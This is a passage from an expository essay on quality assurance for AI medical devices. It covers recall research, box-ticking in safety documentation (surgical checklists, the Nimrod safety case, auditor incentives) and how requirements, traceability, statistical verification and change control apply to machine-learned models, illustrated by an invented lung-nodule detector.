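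Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, goes further. He told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because 510(k) doesn't require them, and called this "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The evidence does not establish that, because companies that choose to run a study may be more careful in other ways, as with factories that seek safety certificates. *PROACTIVE-AI* describes a program that predicts recalls. Its most useful input was the number of patients in clinical trials. The program's developers present this as support for Lee and colleagues' conclusion, but they built it on the same data.

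Research on other medical devices is a further reason for caution. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, found that devices approved through the stricter route, which requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. This is presumably because FDA requires trials for the riskiest products, such as implants that keep people alive, and these are more likely to be recalled whatever their makers do.

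*Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes research by Mooghali and colleagues on 193 high-risk devices approved based on clinical studies. Of these devices, 35.2% later had a serious recall. Most study features did not predict which devices would have one, but the most serious class of recall was less common when the study had a concurrent control group (6.3%) than when it had no controls (33.3%). The studies typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. A trial can therefore miss faults that take years to appear, such as a part that wears out or a model that becomes less accurate as hospitals change their scanners.

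Comparing the causes of recalls would better test whether clinical studies prevent them. If studies work by exposing errors in the model, AI devices with a study should have fewer recalls for missed diagnoses than devices without one, but about as many for flat batteries and cracked handles. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues reports that comparison.

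## When does documentation become box-ticking?

Nearly every maker of an AI medical device must run a quality system, but two companies with equally complete records may differ greatly in how much care they take over their products. Box-ticking means producing the required records without doing the work that would reduce risk. It is rarely deliberate and usually results from ordinary pressures.

### How records drift away from the work

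People often demand records that they don't use themselves. An engineer who keeps a list of known faults to fix them has good reason to keep it accurate. If only an auditor reads the list, it has to look complete on the day of the audit, and its author may never notice that it is wrong. Device makers who add traceability links just before sending a file to FDA are writing for this kind of reader. *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (Boiral, 2003) drew on interviews at Canadian organisations certified to ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. Boiral later compared the rush to update documents before an audit to students cramming for an exam.

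A company can also adopt an entire system for appearances. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because customers and regulators expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. If the official procedure gets in the way of the job, managers keep it on paper and let staff work as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Boiral found certified organisations where people treated the standard as a ceremony, but he also met managers who used it to improve how they worked. This difference may be one reason studies of workplace safety certificates found improvement at some firms and none at others.

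Record-keeping also takes time away from testing. Suppose a tester works 40 hours a week and each test takes half an hour to run. If she must write out every step in advance and save a screenshot of every result, each test might take two hours in total, and she will finish 20 a week. If a short note is enough, each might take 40 minutes, and she will finish 60. The longer records make the 20 tests easier to repeat, but they leave her no time to check 40 other ways the product could fail.

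Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that increase people's confidence in a system without providing any information about how safe it is. The value of a review depends on how likely an unsafe product is to fail it. Suppose managers believe there is an 80% chance that a product is safe, and a safe product passes its review 99% of the time. If an unsafe product would pass only 10% of the time, a pass should raise their confidence to about 98%. If an unsafe product would pass 95% of the time, a pass should raise it only to about 81%. Some teams collect only evidence that supports a product's safety. Almost any product would pass such a review, yet a pass may reassure managers as much as a pass on a stricter one.

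Finally, an activity can continue after it stops being useful. In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Rae and Provan distinguish what organisations do in the name of safety, such as meetings, audits and risk assessments, from whether workers come to harm. They argue that much safety work continues because it serves other purposes, like showing outsiders that the company takes safety seriously. Managers rarely have evidence that a safety form is useless, and few want to have cancelled one before an accident, so the forms accumulate.

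### The surgical checklist

Surgery is an unusually good test of these ideas because researchers have measured both how teams used a checklist and what happened to their patients. The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team confirms 19 items aloud over three pauses, which come before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the second pause, for example, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

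The first trial, reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. Each hospital had a local project leader and support from its administration, and the researchers told the leader where the hospital's practice was weak.

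Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals adopted one and found almost no change in surgical deaths or complications.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* reports a stepped-wedge trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues in Norway. In this design, every group eventually gets the treatment, in random order. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals adopted the checklist a few weeks apart. Specialties that had not yet adopted it served as a comparison, so the researchers could separate the checklist's effect from other changes at the time.

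| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations | 2,212 and 3,083 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant; full use of the checklist only) |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 19.9% to 12.4% |

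Study design explains part of the difference. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, and teams may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them. At one hospital, teams already completed all six tracked safety steps in 94% of operations, and that figure did not change. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication within teams could explain the drop, but so could chance or the effect of being studied.

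The Ontario study had different weaknesses. It used administrative records, which are less reliable for complications than the data that trained collectors gathered in the first trial, and about 61% of the operations were day surgery, where few patients die. But the study was large enough to be informative about deaths. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so a fall of almost half is very unlikely, but a fall of a tenth is quite possible.

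The second possible explanation is that surgical teams did not use the checklist as consistently as hospitals reported. Ontario hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial that accompanied the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A later study, *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), supports his doubt. The researchers watched 51 operations between 2017 and 2019 at one large Canadian hospital that had to report under the Ontario rules. Nurses often ticked every box in the electronic record before the team had carried out the steps. The teams rarely held the final debriefing, but its boxes were always ticked.

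The nurses had practical reasons for recording "yes". If they left a box empty, the system could send them an error report weeks later, when they could no longer remember the operation. Most did not regard "no" as a workable answer, and some thought the software would not let them finish the chart without a "yes". They also had no authority over the surgeons whose behaviour they were recording. The province didn't audit the figures. Facey and colleagues studied a single hospital several years after Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist, so we can't tell from their findings how often this happened in 2010. But the findings do explain how a hospital could report near-perfect compliance while teams skipped parts of the checklist.

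The Norwegian teams used the whole checklist in only 73% of operations, but complications still fell. The figures imply that about 15% of patients had complications when the team used only part or none of it, compared with 19.9% before adoption. Partial use may have helped, or the mix of patients may have changed. Comparing complete with incomplete checklists can mislead. At a Dutch hospital, patients were much less likely to die if the team had completed the checklist, but Urbach and colleagues think much of the gap reflects differences between the patients or teams.

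The third explanation is culture. *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* sets out both sides of a 2019 debate. Haynes and Gawande, who led the first trial, argued that the checklist is a tool for getting teams to talk and needs coaching and time. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a programme with team training had 22% fewer deaths after inpatient surgery. Urbach and Dimick replied that the state as a whole saw no effect, and that hospitals that finish a voluntary programme differ from those that don't. Haynes and Gawande accepted that teams able to improve are also the most likely to use a checklist well.

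Haugen and colleagues surveyed staff during their trial and found no improvement in safety culture, although teams reported coping better with complex situations. So a checklist may prevent complications without first changing a hospital's culture. Study design probably explains much of the large fall in deaths in the first trial, since neither later study found a significant fall. The Norwegian trial makes it likely that checklists reduce complications, though it had only five groups. Ontario may have seen no such effect because hospitals used the checklist poorly, or because its records were too crude to detect one.

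### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet had a safety case, the same kind of structured argument that the FDA recommends for infusion pumps. BAE Systems had written it with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

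The government commissioned a barrister, Haddon-Cave, to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling in flight and ignited on a hot-air pipe. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the task as paperwork. This is the search for confirmation that Rae and Alexander describe. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that earlier incidents should have been a warning, but people who already believe that an aircraft is safe have little reason to look for such incidents.

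Haddon-Cave also found that BAE had left many hazards open or unclassified, and that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading BAE's reports. An independent reader should have seen from the file that the analysis was unfinished.

Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. Hindsight makes such judgements easier, but a safety case for an aircraft should look for hazards like fuel near a hot pipe. He recommended a new approach to safety cases rather than abandoning them. In a statement that December, he noted that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including this one. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

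### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Attitude is hard to regulate, but governments can change auditors' incentives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested such a change in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who therefore had a reason to please it.

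The researchers picked some of the plants at random for a new arrangement. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants, paid the auditors from a central fund at a fixed rate, and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more honestly, and their plants then cut their pollution. Because the plants were chosen at random, selection can't explain this result, though it might explain results for safety certificates. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether central payment, random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements mattered most.

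Companies that want a quality certificate also generally choose and pay their certifier. The Gujarat result gives reason to suspect that these certifiers are lenient, but doesn't prove it. Repeated contact with a company may also make an auditor less vigilant, as FDA's repeat inspections suggest. The Gujarat remedy may be harder to apply to quality certificates, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney again, but it is much harder to check whether a design review six months ago involved serious discussion. Outsiders could check an AI developer's test results more easily than its meetings if they had access to the version of the model that was tested.

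### Approval from outside the team

Many companies require a manager or committee outside the development team to approve every software change. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) examined this practice using surveys of people who work in DevOps, an approach in which the same teams write and run software and release small changes often. Teams that needed outside approval released less often, delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, but did not report a smaller share of failed changes. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

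Committee approval can become box-ticking, probably in part because the committee sees only a summary of each change. If it has an hour to approve 40 changes, it can spend 90 seconds on each, which is enough to check that the form is complete but not to find a mistake in the code. A colleague who knows the program can read the change itself.

The evidence has serious limits. Respondents rated their own teams, and frustration with a committee may have led some to judge other things more harshly. Companies with fragile software may also be more likely to set up committees, in which case the fragility would cause the slow recovery, rather than the committees. A failed change in these surveys typically meant an outage or a hurried repair rather than an injury to a patient.

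The finding is a reason to doubt that approval from someone far from the work adds much, though it does not weaken the case for testing changes before release. Outside reviewers can still be essential when a change affects something the team doesn't know about. For example, engineers at the aviation regulator needed to know about Boeing's change to MCAS.

### What FDA lets manufacturers stop documenting

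FDA has tried to reduce paperwork that adds little to safety. Its *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers the software that manufacturers use to run their factories and quality systems, such as programs that control an oven or track complaints. It does not cover software inside medical devices. Manufacturers still have to show that their production and quality software is fit for its purpose, but FDA recommends that they put no more effort into this than the risk requires.

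The manufacturer first asks what would happen if a particular function failed. FDA calls the process risk high if a failure could foreseeably compromise safety. In one of its examples, a program orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is not high if a qualified person checks the materials before use, because a mix-up should not reach a patient, but it is high if the program also does the checking. By the same reasoning, a machine learning model that accepts or rejects implants with little human review would generally be high risk.

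For functions that are not high risk, manufacturers can test the software without a step-by-step script, a list of expected results or a separate record of every test. They can also rely partly on testing that the software's supplier has already done. The FDA recommends using system logs and other digital records instead of paper copies and screenshots of results that the software already stores. Even for high-risk functions, manufacturers may use unscripted testing where it works better.

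The manufacturer still records what the software is for, the result of the risk analysis, who tested what and when, any faults, and the conclusion. In FDA's example, a tester checks a spreadsheet that graphs manufacturing faults. She accidentally types text into a field meant for numbers, the spreadsheet shows an error, and the company adds a rule that blocks text there. The whole record, including the mistake and the repair, fits on about a page.

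FDA argues that manufacturers should concentrate on the functions whose failure could hurt someone. It also expects the approach to improve quality, but gives no figures on defects or injuries to support this. The approach depends on rating risk correctly. Boeing rated the MCAS hazard too low, and a manufacturer that made the same mistake would keep too little documentation for a function that needed thorough testing.

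### Why keep records at all?

Much paperwork is worth doing even if it does not prevent a particular failure, partly because it creates accountability. If a named person must sign for a decision, that person has a reason to think about it, and colleagues know whom to ask. Facey and colleagues criticize the checklist records, but they also describe accurate charting as a safeguard against operating on the wrong patient or limb, or forgetting antibiotics. The nurses' difficulty was that the system held them accountable for what surgeons did.

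Investigators need records too. Haddon-Cave could identify what the Nimrod team had missed partly because the team had written down its assessment. FDA recommends keeping enough detail about software tests to give the manufacturer a reference point if problems appear later. For a machine learning system, an investigator would at least need to know which version of the model was running, what data the developers had trained it on and which tests it had passed. False records are worse than none, because an investigator who trusted the nurses' ticks would rule out a skipped step that might have caused the harm.

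Records also preserve knowledge when people leave. The feeding pump that nobody could repair because the contractor had left with the source code is an extreme case. More often, a new engineer removes an odd-looking safety check because nobody wrote down why it was there. A short note giving the reason would help her more than a long form proving that a meeting took place.

### How to recognise box-ticking

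A review process may have become box-ticking if it has never stopped a release or forced a significant change. If about one release in 20 has a serious problem and reviewers catch every one, the chance that 60 reviews in a row find nothing is only about 5%. A company with such a record may make unusually good products, hold reviews that miss things, or have engineers who fix problems shortly before the formal review. An investigator should look at earlier drafts and test results before drawing a conclusion.

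Comparing records with what people did is more direct. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) used video and sound recordings of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. According to the medical records, teams had completed 89% of checklist items on average, but the recordings showed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. Even so, a gap this large means the records are a poor guide to how teams used the checklist.

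Other signs are cheaper to check:

| What to look at | Sign of box-ticking | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Times in the electronic record | Approvals come before the tests, or many arrive within a few minutes | Someone entered paper notes in one batch |
| Answers on forms | Nobody ever answers "no" or "not done" | The form covers steps that the software enforces |
| Measurements near a limit | Many results fall just inside it | Engineers designed the product to meet the limit exactly |
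| Use of documents | Nobody opens the hazard list between audits | Engineers keep a working copy elsewhere |
| Failures after release | The hazard list does not change after a new kind of failure | The list already included it |

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether these signs predict accidents, at AI companies or elsewhere. The signs would also become less useful if companies knew that auditors relied on them, because a manager who has to show that reviews sometimes stop releases could delay a trivial release. A test that uses a planted fault is harder to fake. With senior management's agreement, an auditor could add a false test report to the file for a model's next release, showing that the model misses its required accuracy, and see whether any reviewer objects before approving the release.

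## Which quality controls still work when behaviour is learned from data?

Engineers developed most quality controls for products whose behaviour was specified in advance. If an infusion pump ignores a bubble, an engineer can find the responsible line of code and correct it. A trained model has no such line, and nobody can tell from reading its numbers what it will do with a new case. Some controls work as well for a trained model as for a pump. Others work only if the team applies them to the data and test results instead of the code, and a few are much less effective.

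Suppose a company trains a model on chest scans that radiologists have marked, and hospitals use it to point out possible lung nodules to radiologists. Nodules are small spots on a scan that sometimes turn out to be cancer. The main hazard is that the model and the radiologist both miss a nodule, and a patient's cancer goes untreated for months. The company and its figures are invented.

### Requirements and hazards

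Design input depends on people being able to write down what the product should do. Someone can state how large a bubble must stop the pump's motor, but nobody can write a usable rule for recognising every nodule, which is why the company uses machine learning. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that developers typically replace a detailed specification with representative sets of data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, call the difference between what people want from a model and what they can put in writing a "semantic gap". Leaving the requirements implicit in the data saves the work of writing them, but accidents are rare, so the data may contain few examples of the situations that lead to them.

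A team can still write down how well the model must perform and under what conditions. Hawkins and colleagues turn a requirement that a self-driving car identify pedestrians near a crossing into a limit on the box that the model draws around each person. The box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. For cancer screening, they suggest setting rates of correct detections and false alarms, taking into account what human experts achieve and how closely a clinician checks the output.

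A single overall accuracy figure makes a poor requirement. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Accuracy also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. The nodule company therefore sets separate limits for each kind of error. It also requires the model to find at least 90% of nodules (its sensitivity) on low-dose scans, which expose patients to less radiation but produce grainier images. No test can show that 90% is the right number, because choosing it means weighing missed cancers against needless follow-up scans.

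Risk analysis transfers better, because it starts from the harm. A missed nodule is dangerous whatever caused the model to miss it. ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management, therefore still applies, and FDA points manufacturers to a 2022 consensus report, AAMI CR 34971, on how to apply it to machine learning. The new work is finding the causes. Zanon Diaz and colleagues say a risk analysis for a model should cover causes such as data that drift away from the training data, models that fit their test data too closely, and people who trust the output too much. For the nodule detector, this means asking what happens if a hospital buys a new scanner, or if radiologists stop looking carefully at scans that the model leaves unmarked.

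It is much harder to estimate how likely each cause is. An engineer can often use the record of similar sensors to estimate how frequently a pump's sensor will break, but a new model has no such record, and its error rate depends on which patients it sees. The first list of hazards will probably also be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team found that the model could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This hazard was missing from the original analysis, so the team had to reassess the risks.

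### Links without lines of code

Traceability is where learned behaviour causes the most trouble. The pump's table linked each hazard to a design element, such as the routine that adds up small bubbles. The nodule detector has no equivalent, because the code that trains it is generic and could just as easily produce a model that recognises cats. No line of code answers the requirement to find 90% of nodules on low-dose scans. The links have to run through the data, the training run, the evaluation and the monitoring instead:

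| Link | Record for the nodule detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A nodule on a low-dose scan goes unnoticed and treatment starts late |
| Requirement | The model finds at least 90% of nodules on low-dose scans |
| Data requirement | The training data include low-dose scans from every type of scanner in use |
| Data version | Data set 7, with the hospital, scanner, dose and labeller for each scan |
| Training run | Run 212, with its data set, program version, settings and starting model |
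| Evaluation | Results on low-dose scans that nobody used in training |
| Monitoring | Monthly comparison of the model's marks with radiologists' final reports on low-dose scans |

Data lineage is a record of where data came from and what people did to them. Model lineage is a record of the data, program and settings that produced each version of a model. These records are particularly useful when one of those inputs turns out to be faulty. If a company learns that one hospital labelled its scans incorrectly, the records show which models the company trained on those scans and which customers use those models. Without the records, the company would have to treat every model as suspect.

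Still, links from requirements to training data prove less than links to code. A reviewer who follows a link to the pump's bubble counter can read the code and see whether it adds up the bubbles. A link from the requirement to 5,000 low-dose scans shows only that the model could have learned from them, and the evaluation has to show whether it did. There is also no evidence that lineage speeds up repairs. In the maintenance experiment, links helped by leading people to the right code, but a trained model has no corresponding code to find.

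Keeping the records can be expensive. Device makers may have to keep software and validation records for as long as their patients live, which can be more than 70 years. According to Zanon Diaz and colleagues, EU and US device rules do not require makers to keep the raw training images, which are large and costly to store. For images processed after release, the researchers suggest keeping every image of a defect and a random sample of the rest. They also consider lineage more useful in a regulated factory than tools that try to explain a model's decisions, such as heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the model, because there is no agreed way to validate those tools.

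Design review has a similar problem because it assumes that reviewers can follow the design. Reviewers won't find a mistake by reading a model's numbers, but they can challenge the decisions that shaped it, such as which hospitals supplied the scans and who labelled them. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from male patients (93.6%), although hospitals would use it for women too. A reviewer could have spotted this in a one-line summary of the data. Reviewers should check labels just as carefully. In another study they cite, a model made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

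Reviewers should also ask how the team chose the final model. Teams often train many candidates and rank them with a formula. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. Borg and colleagues found that the ranking formula contained essential decisions about trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it. For example, a formula based on overall accuracy could favour a nodule detector that raises fewer false alarms but misses more cancers, without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. Borg and colleagues also found the test results for object detection so unintuitive that staff needed training to read them. An outside reviewer without that training may be unable to assess the results properly.

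Supplier control normally lets a company buy parts to a specification and inspect a sample. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that AI developers often rely on third-party data or on open data with incomplete documentation. They argue that requiring full control over all data would block legitimate work, so the degree of control should depend on the risk. A company that buys a set of labelled scans can still relabel a random few hundred and count the disagreements. A ready-made model is harder to check because the buyer usually cannot see its training data. If the supplier hosts the model and updates it, the buyer's product can change without the buyer doing anything. The closest substitute for inspecting parts is a contract that fixes the version, together with the buyer's own tests before it accepts a new one.

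### Why 57 out of 60 is not enough

Verification relies on a few well-chosen tests to show how the product will behave between them. If a pump stops for a bubble just over the limit and keeps running for one just under it, it will almost certainly handle larger and smaller bubbles correctly. Zanon Diaz and colleagues make the same point about factory cameras, where a rule that rejects parts whose average brightness is too low needs only a few borderline test samples, but a learned model has no known boundary to test around. Measuring how much code the tests run does not help either. A neural network performs nearly the same calculations on every scan, so a single scan could satisfy the aircraft industry's Level C rule that every statement must run at least once.

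Verifying a model is therefore mostly a matter of statistics. Suppose the company tests the nodule detector on 60 low-dose scans, each with one nodule, and it finds 57. The tester compares the 95% result with the requirement of at least 90% and ticks "pass" on the form. But the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 86% to 99%, so the test has not shown that the detector meets the requirement. A model that finds only 87% of such nodules would still find 57 or more out of 60 about 4% of the time.

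If the model finds 285 of 300 nodules, the result is again 95%, but the lower limit of the interval is now about 92%, so the company has shown what it needed to. The forms for the two cases would differ only in the counts.

A small test causes problems under either rule. If the company only requires the model to find 54 of 60 nodules (90%), a model with a true sensitivity of 87% has about a one in three chance of passing. If it requires the lower limit of the interval to reach 90%, the model can miss at most one nodule, and even a model with a true sensitivity of 95% will pass only about one time in five. The remedy is to collect more low-dose scans, and to decide how many before looking at any results.

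Device factories already have a rule for this, the success-run theorem. It gives the number of tests in a row that a method must pass, with no misses, to show a given reliability:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

For high-risk inspections, manufacturers typically use 95% confidence and 99% reliability, which requires detecting 299 defects without a miss. This calculation also works for a trained model, but it assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that occur in use. That assumption can fail because defects are rare in a good factory, so engineers sometimes make artificial ones. The test cases must also be independent, and 299 photographs of ten scratched implants are not 299 independent cases.

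A test set can contain very few patients from a small subgroup. If half of its 60 patients are women and a fifth of those women are over 75, it includes only six women over 75. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that balancing a test set on several traits at once requires either a very large data set or compromises, so a model can perform poorly for people with a particular combination of traits without anyone noticing.

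The test scans must also stay secret from the developers. If engineers look at which three nodules the model missed and adjust it until it finds them, its next score on the same scans will be too high. Mathematical proof can add a little to such tests. Researchers can sometimes prove that a small change to a particular image, such as slight fog on a photograph of a stop sign, will not alter the model's answer. Paterson and colleagues note that these techniques cannot yet handle networks as large as those many industries use.

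### Validation in the hospital

Validation works almost unchanged when behaviour is learned from data. It matters more for a trained model because the written requirements cover less of what the model has to do.

Zanon Diaz and colleagues propose a trial period for factory inspection models in which the model runs on the production line for two or three months with its results hidden, while people continue to inspect every part. The nodule detector could run silently in several hospitals in the same way, and the company could compare its marks with the radiologists' reports. Such a trial might show that the model works badly with one brand of scanner. It would not show how radiologists behave once they can see the marks, so the company needs a second trial with the marks visible.

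Paperwork can easily replace that second trial. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the law into specific checks and sorts them into controls, such as procedures and records, and tests of how the system behaves. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls. A company could confirm that radiologists can overrule the detector without measuring whether they do so when it is wrong.

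Simulators are a common substitute for real conditions, but they have limits. Borg and colleagues trained their pedestrian detector on simulated images and concluded that this particularly weakened the examples without a pedestrian. A real street may contain a statue or a poster of a person, which a simulated street lacks unless somebody adds it. A model's behaviour can also change on its final hardware, because engineers often store its numbers less precisely so that it fits on a small computer. Paterson and colleagues recommend repeating the verification tests on that hardware.

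Like the software in a validated pump, a trained model can stay the same after release, but it can still perform worse when the conditions in which it is used change. If a hospital starts to scan more patients at low dose, a detector that is weaker on those scans will miss more nodules. According to Zanon Diaz and colleagues, device makers generally do not have to revalidate a pass-or-fail inspection unless something goes wrong. For a trained model, validation has to continue after release as monitoring.

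### When the company retrains the model

Change control assumes that a change affects a limited part of the product, so engineers can work out what to test again. Retraining can alter every number in the model. Suppose the company retrains the nodule detector on new scans, nearly all of them at standard dose, and compares the old and new versions on 10,000 test scans:

| Test scans | Old model correct | Retrained model correct |
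|---|---|---|
| 2,700 standard-dose scans with a nodule | 2,592 (96%) | 2,646 (98%) |
| 300 low-dose scans with a nodule | 285 (95%) | 261 (87%) |
| 7,000 scans without a nodule | 6,300 (90%) | 6,440 (92%) |
| All 10,000 scans | 9,177 (91.8%) | 9,347 (93.5%) |

If the procedure only requires overall accuracy to rise, the company will release the new model with complete documentation to justify it. A rule written before the retraining catches the problem if it requires every new version to meet the low-dose requirement on a large enough set of low-dose scans. The new model's 87% is below the limit, and the confidence interval reaches down to about 83%. If the company tested only 60 low-dose scans and ignored the interval, a model this weak would have a one in three chance of passing.

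The retrained model is better for most patients and finds 30 more nodules in total, so someone could reasonably argue for releasing it. The rule makes the company consider the trade-off before accepting it. The company might use the new model for standard-dose scans and keep the old one for the rest. The new data set's lineage record also helps explain the failure, because it shows how few low-dose scans the data set contains.

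A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change, which is impractical for a model that the company wants to retrain every few months. FDA designed the predetermined change control plan for this situation, so that it can review the planned changes once, together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the process, and the 2025 version keeps the same three parts.

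In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on scans from a new type of scanner. It has to say how often it expects to make them, whether they happen automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and evaluate the model, and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. A traceability table shows which methods apply to which change.

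If a retrained model misses a pass mark, the company must record the failure and may not release that change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a corrupted file. Repeated tests give a bad model more chances to pass. A model with a true sensitivity of 87% that needs 54 out of 60 to pass has about a 69% chance of passing at least once in three tests on fresh sets of scans.

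The company also has to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one. Suppose it compared only successive versions and allowed low-dose sensitivity to fall by one percentage point each time. After five updates, sensitivity could drop from 95% to 90% without any version failing. Applying the same one-point limit to the comparison with the original would catch the decline at the second update.

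The plan can protect only the patients its writers thought of. FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they will evaluate, how they will choose the sample size and how they will keep developers from learning too much about test data they reuse. But if nobody lists low-dose scans as a subgroup, the retrained detector can pass even if it performs poorly on them. FDA does not intend to re-review changes that a company makes under an approved plan, so an omission could persist through many updates. A change outside the plan will probably need a new submission.

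### Fixing a model that fails

Corrective action assumes that someone can find the cause of a failure. Suppose a hospital reports that the detector missed a nodule close to the heart. The engineers cannot find the mistake by inspecting the model, so they can only form a theory, perhaps that the training data contained few nodules there, and test it by collecting more scans of nodules in that area and counting the misses.

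If the company adds the missed scan to the training data and retrains the model, the model will probably find that nodule, but it may have learned only to recognise that scan. To confirm the repair, the company needs to test the model on new scans of nodules near the heart that were not in the training data. It also has to repeat the tests for every other group, in case retraining made the detector worse for one of them. Until then, it can tell hospitals not to rely on the detector for that part of the lung, much as Eitan told hospitals to keep its pumps on mains power.

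Many misses will never reach the company as complaints, so it also needs monitoring. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between monitoring a model while it runs, so that the system can switch to a backup when performance drops, and periodically checking whether the original requirements still suit how people use the system. The nodule company could do the second check by comparing its old results with later cancer diagnoses at a few hospitals. This would be slow but would reveal misses that nobody had reported.

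### AMLAS and learning assurance

AMLAS, the subject of both York publications, is a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. The team works through six stages as it develops the model. It decides what the system's safety requires of the model, turns this into measurable requirements, gathers data to match, trains and selects a model, verifies it on data that had no influence on the training, and tests and monitors it in the complete system. At the end of each stage, the team writes down why its evidence supports its claims and what it has assumed. These arguments form a safety case for the model.

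The written argument is harder to complete mechanically than a form. For the nodule detector, the team would have to explain why low-dose scans from four hospitals represent those from forty, and a critic could dispute the explanation. The argument can still be done badly, as the Nimrod safety case shows. AMLAS also starts from the hazards of the whole system, so if someone has underestimated one of them, as Boeing did with MCAS, the error will persist through all six stages, however careful the argument is.

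Several teams have tried the method. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first comprehensive use by people outside the group that invented it. They applied it to an emergency braking system that ran only in a simulator under very restricted driving conditions, and it still required 34 pieces of evidence and a large safety case. Paterson and colleagues mention its use in a satellite system that warns of wildfires and a model that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the sepsis project, the hardest part was defining unsafe treatment, which clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to do together. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components (2025)* extends the method to models that learn by trial and error.

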